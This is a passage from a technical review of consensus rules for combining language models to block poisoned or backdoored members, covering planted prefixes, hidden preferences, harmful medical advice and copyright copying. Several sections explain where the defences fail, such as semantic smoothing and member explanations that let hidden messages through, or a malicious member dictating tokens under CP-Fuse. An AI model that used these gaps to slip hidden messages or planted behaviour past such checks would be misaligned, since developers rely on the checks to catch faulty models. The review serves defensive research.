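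The developers set the allowance at 3 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), or 600 nats over 200 tokens. The safe model would reproduce a typical 50-token stretch of protected text with a probability of about $e^{-160}$, so an allowance of 160 nats is enough to permit reproduction with certainty. Vijayavallabh found that the total allowance was too large to provide a guarantee for any of the 758 protected passages tested.

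A much smaller allowance provides some guarantee but may leave little benefit. At 0.5 nats per token, the system has at most a 63% probability of reproducing the typical stretch. At that allowance, language-model judges in Vijayavallabh's main comparison rated the system's answers no better than the safe model's.

The alternative is to let the safe model write n complete drafts and choose one by any method. This makes a response at most n times as likely as it is under the safe model. The factor n plays the same role as R in consensus sampling, and neither guarantee weakens as responses get longer, because the system chooses among complete responses. But writing more drafts takes more computation, and choosing among them can't produce an answer that the safe model couldn't write.

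The minimum rule does better than it might seem from this comparison. A factor of 57 over 200 tokens is only about 4 nats, far less than the 160 nats of protection for a typical stretch. The rule's guarantee against verbatim copying fails only when the overlap at each token is very low.

### A preference for generic wording

Rescaling at every token can also change which harmless answers the system prefers. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities. The product, like the minimum, favours text that is likely under both prompts. The researchers generated 200 completions and scored each one twice, once by rescaling the product at every token and once by multiplying the probabilities of the complete text.

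The token-level scores gave too much weight to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author. Both prompts make "a" a fairly likely next word, and the token-level rule favors it before it is clear how the sentence will end. To check which method matched the intention, Chan and colleagues scored the completions again under the single prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores correlated with these new scores at 0.958, and the token-level scores at only 0.090.

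This result comes from one pair of prompts on an old, small model, so the gap may be a different size in current systems. But the cause is general. A rule that checks only the next token can choose a word that all the members accept but that leads to answers none of them would be likely to give.

Chan and colleagues reduce the problem by writing several drafts in parallel. Their method, sequential Monte Carlo, gives each draft a weight as it grows, drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. With enough drafts, the results approach those of combining whole responses. The method therefore recovers some of what token-level rules lose, but it requires more computation. It also works with bytes instead of tokens, so it can combine models with different vocabularies. Narang and colleagues didn't have to handle different vocabularies, because all the members in each test came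 from the same base model.

### When one member lacks a useful habit

Because the minimum rule needs support from every member, it can remove a useful behaviour that only one of them never learned. Narang and colleagues therefore also use a quorum rule, which replaces the lowest probability with the q-th largest:

$$s_q(v \mid h) = q\text{-th largest of } \pi_1(v \mid h), \dots, \pi_m(v \mid h)$$

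$m$ is the number of members. With q = m the quorum rule is the minimum rule, and with q = 1 it takes the maximum. Suppose four members give a token the probabilities 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.001. The minimum is 0.001, but a quorum of three gives 0.80. A base-relative version of the quorum rule changes the base model's probability if at least q members moved it in the same direction.

To test the quorum rule, the researchers trained four members on 1,000 examples each, using a different prefix for each member ("Eagle:", "Topaz:", "Birch:" and "Cobalt:"). The examples for three members ended with jokes, but the researchers deleted the jokes from the fourth member's examples. They then gave the combined system 32 ordinary requests four times each.

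The minimum rule kept the joke in none of the 128 responses, while a quorum of three kept it in 104. Neither rule let a prefix through. Under the minimum rule, the fourth member effectively blocked a harmless habit that the other three shared.

The number of members doesn't seem to have been the problem. In a separate trial with eight members that had all learned to tell jokes, the minimum rule kept the joke in 117 of 128 responses and a quorum of three kept it in 122. Narang and colleagues had expected the minimum rule to do much worse. They found that members with a low probability for the joke usually spread the rest over many alternatives and rarely gave ending the response a high probability, so the joke was still chosen after rescaling. A member that had learned to stop without a joke was much more damaging.

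A quorum of three out of four also stops a single member from blocking every alternative to a planted token. If the other three members are safe, each token's score always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities they give it. However, three members can now pass on a fault they share. In the medical tests, a quorum of three gave bad advice in 1 of 80 responses with one harmful member and in 36 of 80 with three.

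The quorum should therefore be larger than the number of members that share any one fault, but no larger than the number that have learned the useful behaviour. A developer can know fairly well how many members have learned the behaviour from how the datasets were commissioned. But the developer has to guess how many share a fault that nobody has found, and that guess would be wrong if one supplier posed as several.

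### When members word the same thing differently

A quorum doesn't help when members have learned the same behaviour in different words. If one member introduces its jokes with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", neither token has the support of both. Semantic smoothing, the fourth device, adds support for different wordings before the consensus rule compares the members. At each token it works as follows:

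1. Every member writes a few short continuations of the text so far. Narang and colleagues used four, with up to six tokens each.
2. A separate model converts each continuation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system measures how similar the members' continuations are.
3. If another member's continuation is similar enough to one of a member's own, the first token of the other continuation gains probability in that member's distribution.
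4. The system rescales each distribution and applies the minimum or base-relative rule. It discards the short continuations.

For member $i$, the new distribution is

$$\tilde{\pi}_i(v) \propto \pi_i(v) + \lambda \sum_{r} \rho_i(r) \sum_{r' \text{ starting with } v} K(r, r')\, G(r, r')$$

The first sum covers the member's own continuations $r$, and the second covers the most similar continuations $r'$ from other members. The weight $\rho_i(r)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the member assigns to the tokens in $r$. $K$ divides the support among the similar continuations, giving the largest share to the closest match. $G$ is 1 if the similarity reaches a threshold, here 0.70, and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$, here 0.5, sets the strength of the adjustment.

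Suppose the first member gives "Joke" a probability of 0.95 and "Humor" 0.001, and the second has these values reversed. All four continuations from each member begin with its higher-probability word, every pair is similar enough, and each $\rho$ is 0.9. The first member's score for "Humor" then increases by $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. After rescaling, its probabilities are about 0.34 for "Joke" and 0.64 for "Humor", and the second member's are the reverse. Each word's minimum score across the two members rises from 0.001 to about 0.34.

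In the actual test, the minimum rule without smoothing kept either marker in only 5 of 128 responses. With smoothing, it kept a marker in 111 responses, of which 53 had "Joke:" and 58 had "Humor:". The base-relative rule with smoothing kept a marker in 77. None of these systems let through a prefix, and whole-output consensus again answered none of its 64 requests.

The test was easy for smoothing because the system reduced a continuation such as "Joke: why" to the label "joke" before measuring similarity. It then only had to detect that "joke" and "humor" are related. Two explanations of the same idea, or two programs that solve the same problem, would be much harder to match. Narang and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

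Smoothing may also weaken protection against hidden messages. A model can hide information in its choice between phrasings that mean the same thing, and smoothing makes the rule ignore those differences. A safe member might give a planted phrasing almost no probability, but smoothing would raise that probability because the phrasing means the same as a likelier one. The bound derived above would then hold only relative to the smoothed members.

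The combined system needs much more computation because two members generate up to 48 tokens for every token of the response. Narang and colleagues avoid this extra computation in everyday use by training a new model on the combined system's responses. The model trained on the smoothed responses kept a marker in 110 of 128 responses in each of three runs. The version trained on the quorum's responses kept the joke in 115. Neither version produced a prefix, but the token-level bound applies only to the combined system, not to models trained on its responses.

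### CP-Fuse: weights that depend on the text so far

The rules above treat each token separately and keep no account of which member has been shaping the response. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, propose a method that does keep such an account. Their method, CP-Fuse, combines two models trained on different sets of protected works, as CP-Δ by Vyas and colleagues does. At each token it uses

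$$\log p(y_t) = \alpha_t \log p_1(y_t) + \beta_t \log p_2(y_t) + \gamma_t$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the members' probabilities for the next token and $\gamma_t$ makes the result add up to 1. The token-level version of CP-Δ that they test fixes both weights at one half, which gives the rescaled geometric mean. CP-Fuse chooses new weights at every step. It looks for the distribution $p$ that makes the larger of these two quantities, one for each member $i$, as small as possible:

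$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i) + \log \frac{p(\text{text so far})}{p_i(\text{text so far})}$$

The first term measures how far the combined system's next-token distribution differs from member $i$'s. The second measures how much more likely the text so far is under the combined system than under that member. Suppose the system has begun to copy a story that only member 1 has memorised. The text is then far less likely under member 2, so the second term is large for member 2 and the weights shift towards it. Abad and colleagues prove that either the next token then makes the two members' log-probabilities for the text equal on average, or the system takes the token from member 2 alone.

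Abad and colleagues tested CP-Fuse on 7-billion-parameter models, using LLaMa2 for text and StarCoder for code. They trained each member on its own 3,000 examples for 50 passes, far more than usual, so that it would memorise them. They then prompted the systems with the beginnings of training examples and measured the longest exact copies, averaging over the worst 5% of cases. On Python code, the members copied about 1,400 characters of their own data. CP-Δ copied about 280 and CP-Fuse about 70. A member prompted with the other member's data matched about 44 characters, so CP-Fuse copied little more than would match by chance.

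The next table compares quality on new prompts. Each of the first three rows covers one set of programming problems and shows how often the system's first program passed all the tests. The last row shows how a language model rated the fluency of stories.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | CP-Δ | CP-Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 43% | 42% | 45% | 47% |
| MBPP | 44% | 44% | 46% | 43% |
| HumanEval | 29% | 28% | 29% | 28% |
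| Story fluency, out of 5 | 2.17 | 2.16 | 2.15 | 2.17 |

CP-Fuse scored 4 points above the better member on APPS and 1 point below it on the other two sets. With about 500 test prompts per dataset, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so these results show no clear gain or loss. Random sampling at a high temperature left fluency almost unchanged, at 2.16. A filter that blocks copied runs of ten tokens did noticeably worse, scoring 32% on APPS and 1.70 for fluency. The filter sometimes broke a program by changing a variable name.

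One measure, perplexity, did get worse. It is higher when the generated text is less predictable, and on new prompts for mathematical abstracts it was 1.61 for CP-Fuse and 1.41 and 1.23 for its members. Abad and colleagues attribute higher perplexity to less copying, since memorised text is extremely predictable. That explains the results on training prompts better than those on new ones, where the members copied little. Less predictable text isn't necessarily worse, though, and the other scores don't suggest that it was here.

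The comparison favours CP-Fuse in two ways. The members had trained until they memorised their data, and stories rated about 2.2 out of 5 have little quality to lose. Abad and colleagues also don't compare CP-Fuse with one model trained on both halves of the data, which many developers would otherwise use. Combining these two members lost almost no quality relative to either of them, but a normally trained single model might have done better.

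The protection depends on each protected work appearing in only one half of the data. If a famous passage appears in both halves, both members can memorise it, and there is no imbalance between them for the weights to correct. CP-Fuse would also be a poor defence against sabotage. When member 1 has dominated the text so far, the system may take the next token from member 2 alone, and if member 2 is malicious, no other model can block its choice.

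## How much useful behaviour survives in experiments?

The intent-and-medical experiment by Narang and colleagues shows most clearly what token-level rules keep and lose, because it includes separate scores for every member model. All six members learned the same intent task. Three also learned harmful medical advice, and the other three learned sound advice. Each system then labelled 360 new commands and answered each of 16 medical questions five times. A language model judged the medical answers without being shown which system had written them.

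| Model | Correct intent, of 360 | Bad medical advice, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before this training | 237 (65.8%) | 1 (1.3%) |
| Harmful member 1 | 314 (87.2%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Harmful member 2 | 312 (86.7%) | 46 (57.5%) |
| Harmful member 3 | 314 (87.2%) | 44 (55.0%) |
| Sound member 1 | 310 (86.1%) | 3 (3.8%) |
| Sound member 2 | 309 (85.8%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Sound member 3 | 307 (85.3%) | 2 (2.5%) |

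The intent scores don't distinguish the harmful members from the others. A developer who tested only the intent task and picked the top scorer would have deployed a model that gives bad advice in about half of its medical answers.

Narang and colleagues combined the members in three groups of four. In the group with three harmful members and one sound one, the base-relative rule got 86.9% of the intents right (95% interval 83.3% to 90.3%) and gave bad advice in 3.8% of its medical answers. The four members averaged 86.8% of intents right and bad advice in 41.3% of medical answers. The rule kept the average member's accuracy and gave as little bad advice as the sound member. It got one fewer of the 360 intent requests right than the most accurate member.

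The other two groups gave similar results. The rule scored 86.7% on intent in both. The members averaged 86.1% in the group with one harmful member and 86.5% in the group with two. In each group, the rule gave one more bad medical answer than the safest member.

| Share of medical answers with bad advice | One harmful, three sound | Two and two | Three harmful, one sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 15.3% | 29.1% | 41.3% |
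| Safest member | 2.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Base-relative rule | 3.8% (0–7.5%) | 5.0% (0–11.3%) | 3.8% (0–10.0%) |
| Minimum rule | 10.0% (2.5–20.0%) | 16.3% (3.8–31.3%) | 16.3% (6.3–28.8%) |
| Quorum of three | 1.3% (0–3.8%) | 16.3% (7.5–26.3%) | 45.0% (31.3–60.0%) |
| Merged model | 6.3% (0–13.8%) | 23.8% (7.5–42.5%) | 36.3% (22.5–51.3%) |
| One model trained on all the data | 21.3% (8.8–36.3%) | 23.8% (16.3–31.3%) | 42.5% (28.8–57.5%) |

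The brackets give 95% intervals, which allow for the repeated questions. They are wide enough that the base-relative rule could be noticeably worse than the safest member. One of the rule's answers in the first group also could not be classified, so that group missed a standard Narang and colleagues had set in advance.

Merging and pooled training kept the useful behaviour as well as the three token-level rules did. Across the three groups, all five methods scored between 85.0% and 87.8% on intent, and their intervals overlapped heavily. The methods differed more in how well they limited harm. When one member in four was harmful, merging did nearly as well as the base-relative rule, and a merged model takes no more compute to run than a single member. With three harmful members, however, the base-relative rule's rate of bad advice was 32.5 percentage points lower than the merged model's (interval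 18.8 to 47.5) and 38.8 points lower than that of the model trained on all the data (26.3 to 52.5).

Harmful training in one subject can also affect a model's behaviour in others, so Narang and colleagues collected 320 answers to broader questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The base-relative rule gave 3 to 5 seriously misaligned answers in each group, compared with 12 to 34 for the merged and pooled models.

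The base-relative rule does all this without identifying the sound members, but it could fall back on a trustworthy base model, which gave bad advice in only one of 80 answers. The test also counted bad advice without measuring the quality of the other answers. If the rule discarded better advice that the sound member had learned, the scores would not reflect it.

### A small loss on details

Performance does drop in a harder part of the same task, extracting the details of a command. In "wake me at seven on Friday", the intent is to set an alarm, and the details are the time and the day. Narang and colleagues scored this extraction with F1, which falls when a system misses details or adds wrong ones.

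| System | F1 for details | Everything correct, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2% | 107 |
| Harmful member 2 | 73.5% | 218 |
| Harmful member 3 | 74.4% | 225 |
| Base-relative rule, three groups | 71.4–72.4% | 213–215 |
| Minimum rule, three groups | 74.7–75.4% | 223–231 |
| Quorum of three, three groups | 75.2–76.1% | 223–228 |

In the group with three harmful members, which includes both members in this table, the base-relative rule scored an F1 of 71.6%, 1.9 points below one of them and 2.9 below the other. Training had raised these members' F1 by 32 to 33 points, so the rule kept 91% to 94% of the gain. On intent, it kept about 99% of the most accurate member's gain.

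The loss is small enough that chance could explain some of it. But the base-relative rule scored lower than the minimum rule in all three groups, and a loss is likely because the base model it falls back on is poor at this task. Extracting the exact wording of a detail probably gives the combined models more chances to disagree than choosing one intent from a fixed list. A developer whose base model is very weak at the task can therefore expect a larger loss than the intent scores suggest.

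### Shared faults and the quorum

The quorum of three gave 1 bad medical answer out of 80 with one harmful member, 13 with two, and 36 with three.

The last figure is no surprise, because three harmful members can form a quorum by themselves. The 13 bad answers with two harmful members are more troubling. Narang and colleagues advise setting the quorum above the number of members that share any one fault, as a quorum of three does here. Yet the rule gave bad advice in 16.3% of its answers, compared with 3.8% and 6.3% for the two sound members.

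Rescaling is a plausible explanation. Suppose that the two harmful members give a harmful token a probability of 0.60 and a sound token 0.05, and that the two sound members reverse these figures. All four assign the same probabilities to the other tokens, which total 0.35. The third-largest probability is then 0.05 for both the harmful and the sound token. The scores add up to 0.45, so rescaling raises the harmful token to about 0.11, more than twice what the sound members give it. The harmful members can't raise the harmful token's score by themselves, but they can lower the sound token's score, which gives the harmful token a larger share after rescaling.

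The minimum rule has the same weakness. With three harmful members it also gave 13 bad answers, although it requires the support of all four. To choose a quorum, the developer therefore needs to know both how many members share a fault and how many support the harmless alternative. The second number is harder to find out for a fault that nobody has noticed.

### Prefixes and hidden preferences

The prefix test is easier because the members agree on nearly everything after the opening words. The minimum rule kept most of the jokes and let no prefix through in 320 responses, so the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of prefixes is 0% to 1.2%.

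In the hidden-preference test, both members had learned to end responses with a joke. Training on number sequences had also led one to prefer pandas and the other eagles. Narang and colleagues measured how much more often each system named the two animals than the base model did, adding up the increases and ignoring any decreases.

The base-relative rule kept the joke in 5,651 of 6,400 responses, or 88.3%. Its answers named eagles 385 times out of 1,800, compared with 357 for the base model, and pandas 86 times out of 2,000, compared with 92. The measure of unwanted preference counts only increases over the base model, so it came to 1.6 percentage points, all from eagles. A system with no hidden preference would score about 0.8 points on average by chance, and 1.6 could easily be chance too, so there is no good evidence that any of the preference survived.

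Merging and pooled training also kept the joke, but Narang and colleagues found that they let more of the preference through.

### Commercial models with truncated probabilities

In the tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Kimi K2.6, Narang and colleagues gave the two members standing instructions, one with a mild preference for pandas and the other for eagles. For 80 ordinary requests, both instructions also included a request to end the response with a joke. The table shows the joke results alongside those for the 200 animal questions.

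| System | Joke, of completed responses | Extra mentions of the two animals | No answer to animal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct** | | | |
| Panda member | 80 of 80 | 74.5 points | 0% |
| Eagle member | 78 of 80 | 64.0 points | 0% |
| Minimum rule | 79 of 79 | 1.4 points | 30.5% |
| Base-relative rule | 76 of 80 | 2.3 points | 10.0% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | | | |
| Panda member | 80 of 80 | 41.0 points | 0% |
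| Eagle member | 80 of 80 | 33.5 points | 0% |
| Minimum rule | 68 of 68 | 5.1 points | 22.0% |
| Base-relative rule | 80 of 80 | 1.5 points | 0.5% |

Both rules removed nearly all of the preference. The standard errors are between 0.9 and 1.8 points, so most of the remaining preference could be noise.

The minimum rule's perfect joke scores cover only the requests it completed. With Kimi K2.6, it completed only 68 of the 80 ordinary requests, none of which had anything to do with animals. It therefore delivered a joke for 85% of the requests, compared with 100% for either member. The base-relative rule answered all 80 and included a joke in every answer.

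On the animal questions with Kimi K2.6, the members' lists of likely tokens stopped overlapping inside the animal's name or just after it. Requesting longer lists would not have helped, because the provider had discarded the least likely tokens and reported their probability as zero. With complete probabilities the rule could have answered, but only by rescaling the tiny amount of probability that the members shared, which is when a planted token is most dangerous.

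The researchers measured the abstention rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct under favourable conditions, using the mildest of three wordings. With the strongest wording, the minimum rule had abstained on three quarters of the animal questions. The researchers reused the mildest wording for Kimi K2.6 without adjusting it.

The results extend the evidence to a larger model, but under restrictions that many developers would not accept. The provider has to reveal token probabilities and let the model continue text it did not write. Narang and colleagues also had to turn off the reasoning that Kimi K2.6 normally writes before an answer. Long reasoning would give the members many more places to disagree, and this experiment can't show how well the rules would work in that case.

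### Training one model on the combined answers

Narang and colleagues use the combined system mainly to produce training data for a single model. The method, called distillation, has three steps:

1. Train one member on each dataset.
2. Discard the original responses in the datasets and let the combined system write new ones to the same prompts.
3. Train a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new responses.

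Only the student goes into use. The table compares each combined system with its student.

| Experiment | Useful behaviour, system → student | Unwanted behaviour, system → student |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 305 → 301 of 320 | 0 → 0 of 320 |
| Hidden preference | 88.3% → 86.2% | 1.6 → 0.6 points |
| Intent, one harmful member | 312 → 311 of 360 | 3 → 4 of 80 |
| Intent, two harmful members | 312 → 315 of 360 | 4 → 3 of 80 |
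| Intent, three harmful members | 313 → 312 of 360 | 3 → 2 of 80 |
| Joke and medical advice | 251 → 203 of 320 | 5 → 12 of 320 |

In the intent experiment, the students were practically indistinguishable from the systems that taught them, and the 95% intervals for the differences all include zero. The hidden-preference student lost about two points of joke retention, which chance alone is unlikely to explain with 6,400 responses on each side.

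The hidden-preference result is also reassuring because the student could have picked up the preference from the combined system's text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can pick up traits from another model's output, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait, when both started from the same weights. Distillation from consensus meets this condition, since the student and the members share a base model. Yet the student's excess of 0.6 points is no more than chance would produce.

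Distillation worked less well in the joke-and-medical-advice experiment. The student kept the joke in 63% of its medical answers, compared with 78% for the combined system, and gave bad advice in 12 of 320 answers instead of 5. It still gave fewer than half as many bad answers as the model trained on all the data, although that model kept more jokes. Narang and colleagues caution that the model and judge versions differed somewhat between the two runs, so distillation may not fully explain the decline. A developer should still test the student directly rather than assume that it matches the combined system's scores.

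With four members, the base-relative rule needs five model evaluations per token, while the student needs one. In the intent experiment, the combined system wrote 4,096 training responses, which took about as many evaluations as 20,480 responses from a single model. Because the student uses four fewer evaluations per token, it makes up for this after roughly 5,000 responses of similar length, not counting the compute used to train it.

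Less data may be enough for simple behaviours. In the test where members introduced jokes with different words, students trained for 100 steps on about 250 responses kept a marker 84% of the time, compared with 86% for those trained on about 1,000. Students trained for only 50 steps on the smaller set kept one 56% of the time.

### What members with a common base leave untested

The members in each test shared a base model, so they probably overlapped far more than models from separate companies would. The trained members also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether independently collected datasets differ enough in their faults while otherwise producing similar enough behaviour.

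If one faulty model produced all the datasets, consensus would preserve the fault. Egan and colleagues study this case by training the same base model on several different tasks, all with data from one model that has a hidden trait, and looking for a change in the weights that is nearly the same every time. They reason that useful skills vary from task to task, while the trait does not. Consensus relies on almost the opposite assumption, that whatever all the members learned is what the developer wanted. Both assumptions can be right, because Narang and colleagues compare datasets from different sources for one task, while Egan and colleagues compare datasets from one source for different tasks. The consensus assumption would be wrong for a developer who bought datasets from several suppliers without knowing that they had all used the same model to write them.

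### General helpfulness

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the general helpfulness of models combined by a consensus rule with that of the best single model in the group. The closest evidence comes from systems that average the models' token probabilities, so no model has a veto.

*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 ways of combining models, including averaging. Three members specialised in different kinds of data. Averaging scored below the best single model in all six areas tested, including mathematics (58.7% against 77.4%), programming (48.2% against 55.3%) and following instructions. Two ways of merging the same models' weights scored above the best single model in every area.

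Averaging also lowered scores in other tests, with some odd exceptions. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026), three specialised models scored lower when averaged than their mean individual score on at least ten of 15 tasks. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 55.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but rose from 65.6% to 73.7% on MMLU-redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But when *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) averaged five specialised models, they scored 28.2% on MMLU-redux, barely better than guessing among four options. The same five models scored 67.7% when merged.

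All three studies used the MoCo software, so a flaw in how it implements averaging could have affected all of them. The losses are surprisingly large given the intent experiment, where no token-level rule lost more than about a point of intent accuracy against the best member. Another possible cause is that every member in the intent experiment had learned the task, whereas a mathematics specialist may be the only member that can solve a given problem. Averaging lowers the probability of that member's answer, and the minimum rule would probably lower it further.

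Yang and colleagues also added one malicious model to the five ordinary ones. The average score over ten datasets rose from 48.7% to 50.0% with either of two kinds of malicious training. Averaging may be enough protection against a model that only performs poorly, if the others outnumber it. The tests don't cover a rare planted response, which averaging would still return too often.

Systems that select among complete responses can do better than their best member. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), models grade one another's answers and the system returns the one with the best grades. The paper reports average scores of 67.4% and 67.8% for two versions of this method on four datasets, about 5 points above the strongest single model. This kind of selection favours answers that other models recognise as good, even if they would never have written them. That avoids a major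 drawback of consensus, but it doesn't protect against a hidden message that the graders can't detect.

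## What is gained and lost by requiring agreement on final answers?

When a question has a short answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, a system can compare its models' answers directly. Each model solves the problem on its own, and the system responds only if a quorum, say three of four models, gives the same answer. The rule doesn't use the models' probabilities, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

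Models agree much more easily on final answers than on complete responses, because many different responses lead to the same answer. Suppose one model answers "B" with probability 0.90 and another with probability 0.85, but they never explain their answers in the same words. Their overlap is zero on complete responses but at least 0.85 on final answers, because each model's probability of answering "B" is the sum of the probabilities of all its responses that end in "B".

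If the members agree only on the final answer and the system also returns one member's explanation, that explanation could carry a hidden message that the others had no chance to veto. A system that returns only a choice among four options can convey at most two bits.

### A panel of four models

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested a rule requiring agreement on final answers, using Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The table covers mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder OlympiadBench), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and ten-option questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro). Accuracy is the share of returned answers that are correct.

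| Test | Accuracy when always answering | Three of four agree: coverage, accuracy | All four agree: coverage, accuracy | Answers withheld by unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 94.2%, 98.5% | 85.0%, 99.5% | 55 right, 20 wrong |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 71.8%, 88.8% | 53.4%, 92.5% | 162 right, 152 wrong |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 31.3%, 69.4% | 13.1%, 76.9% | 53 right, 119 wrong |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 77.7%, 55.9% | 48.0%, 70.2% | 121 right, 399 wrong |

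Requiring unanimity withholds answers without changing any, so the last column follows from the others. On MATH-500, it withholds almost three right answers for every wrong one, mainly because the panel made few mistakes to begin with. On MMLU-Pro, it withholds more than three wrong answers for every right one, but 143 of the 480 answers it returns are wrong.

These figures compare the panel with itself. For individual members, Liu reports only majority votes over twelve samples each from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The panel beat both on six of seven tests, usually by a few points or less, but on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition it scored 43.3% against DeepSeek's 53.3%. The other two members may well be stronger, since removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the panel's score on the 2024 competition from 70% to 77%.

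A programming test allows a comparison between requiring unanimity and using the best member alone. Two programs "agree" if they produce identical outputs on a shared set of inputs. All four models agreed on 147 of 164 problems, and 140 of those programs passed the final tests. The best member alone would have passed on 153 problems and failed on 11. Compared with that member, unanimity lost 13 working programs and avoided 4 faulty ones. Liu argues that one rarely knows the best member in advance. That is a fair point for a new kind of task, but less so when a developer has a few hundred questions with known answers.

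Voting loses more accuracy when the models differ widely in ability. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% and the weakest 57.7%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority outvoted a right answer on about 14% of them.

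Using four models also requires four calls per question. Liu reduces this by asking two models first and the other two only if the first two disagree. This matches the accuracy of a full panel that answers every question, with an average of 2.2 calls on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA. But two models can then settle an answer, which gives up much of the protection of requiring all four to agree.

### Errors that agreement can't remove

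Shared misconceptions can keep accuracy low even when all the models agree. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If the models err independently, a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options. If they share a misconception, they all give the same wrong answer on 10% of the questions. On the rest, they err independently, often enough to keep each model's overall accuracy at 80%.

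| Models that must all agree | Independent errors: right, wrong | Accuracy | Shared misconception: right, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 20% | 80% | 80%, 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 51.2%, 0.09% | 99.8% | 63.2%, 10.0% | 86.3% |
| 5 | 32.8%, under 0.001% | over 99.9% | 49.9%, 10.0% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 10.7%, almost 0% | over 99.9% | 27.7%, 10.0% | 73.5% |

When errors are independent, requiring stricter agreement discards many answers, but nearly all the remaining ones are right. With the shared misconception, going from three models to ten discards more than half of the right answers but none of the shared errors, so the returned answers are less reliable than a single model's.

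Liu calls the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the shared-error floor. Let $m$ be the number of members, $p$ a member's chance of getting a particular question right, and $c$ the chance that a model that errs picks the common wrong answer. In Liu's simplest version,

$$\text{floor} = c^m \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^m\big]$$

where the average runs over easy and hard questions. Take four models with an average accuracy of 80% and $c = 0.8$. If all questions are equally hard, all four models err on 0.16% of them, and the floor is 0.07%. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, because some questions are hard for everyone, all four err on 7.0% and the floor is 2.9%. With eight such models it would be 0.7%. It is therefore a floor for a given panel, and adding members lowers it unless the new ones make the same mistakes.

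Liu measured a floor of 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure comes from only six unanimous answers that were marked wrong. Two of them were right, but the grading program didn't recognise their format. For a third question, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. Correcting the two grading errors raises the accuracy of unanimous answers on GPQA from 76.9% to 84.6%. The sample is also so small that the original figure, 20 right answers out of 26, has a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 89%.

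The MMLU-Pro figure is also somewhat suspect. Liu attributes it to the ten answer options, which supposedly force wrong answers to coincide, but more options should make accidental agreement rarer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B answer 4,158 questions from the same benchmark. Before any discussion, the three models agreed on 53% of the questions, and only about 5% of those agreements were wrong, compared with 30% in Liu's test. The subjects and models differ, but the gap is large enough that a fault in Liu's prompts or grading may have inflated the floor.

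### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Even so, shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

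Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on GPQA. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from their general preferences among the options. Each comparison uses only 12 to 15 questions, and the difference for the largest Claude model could be due to chance.

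Some of the agreement between models may have nothing to do with knowledge. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version both avoided option D, regardless of its content. The smaller model's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders in only 35% of cases. Shuffling the options separately for each member would be an easy way to stop a shared bias against one position from counting as consensus.

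The choice of models matters a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Across four pairs of models on GPQA, the figure ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Liu's tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. A developer would do better to measure shared errors on questions from the intended use than to rely on company names.

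### What a conformal guarantee promises

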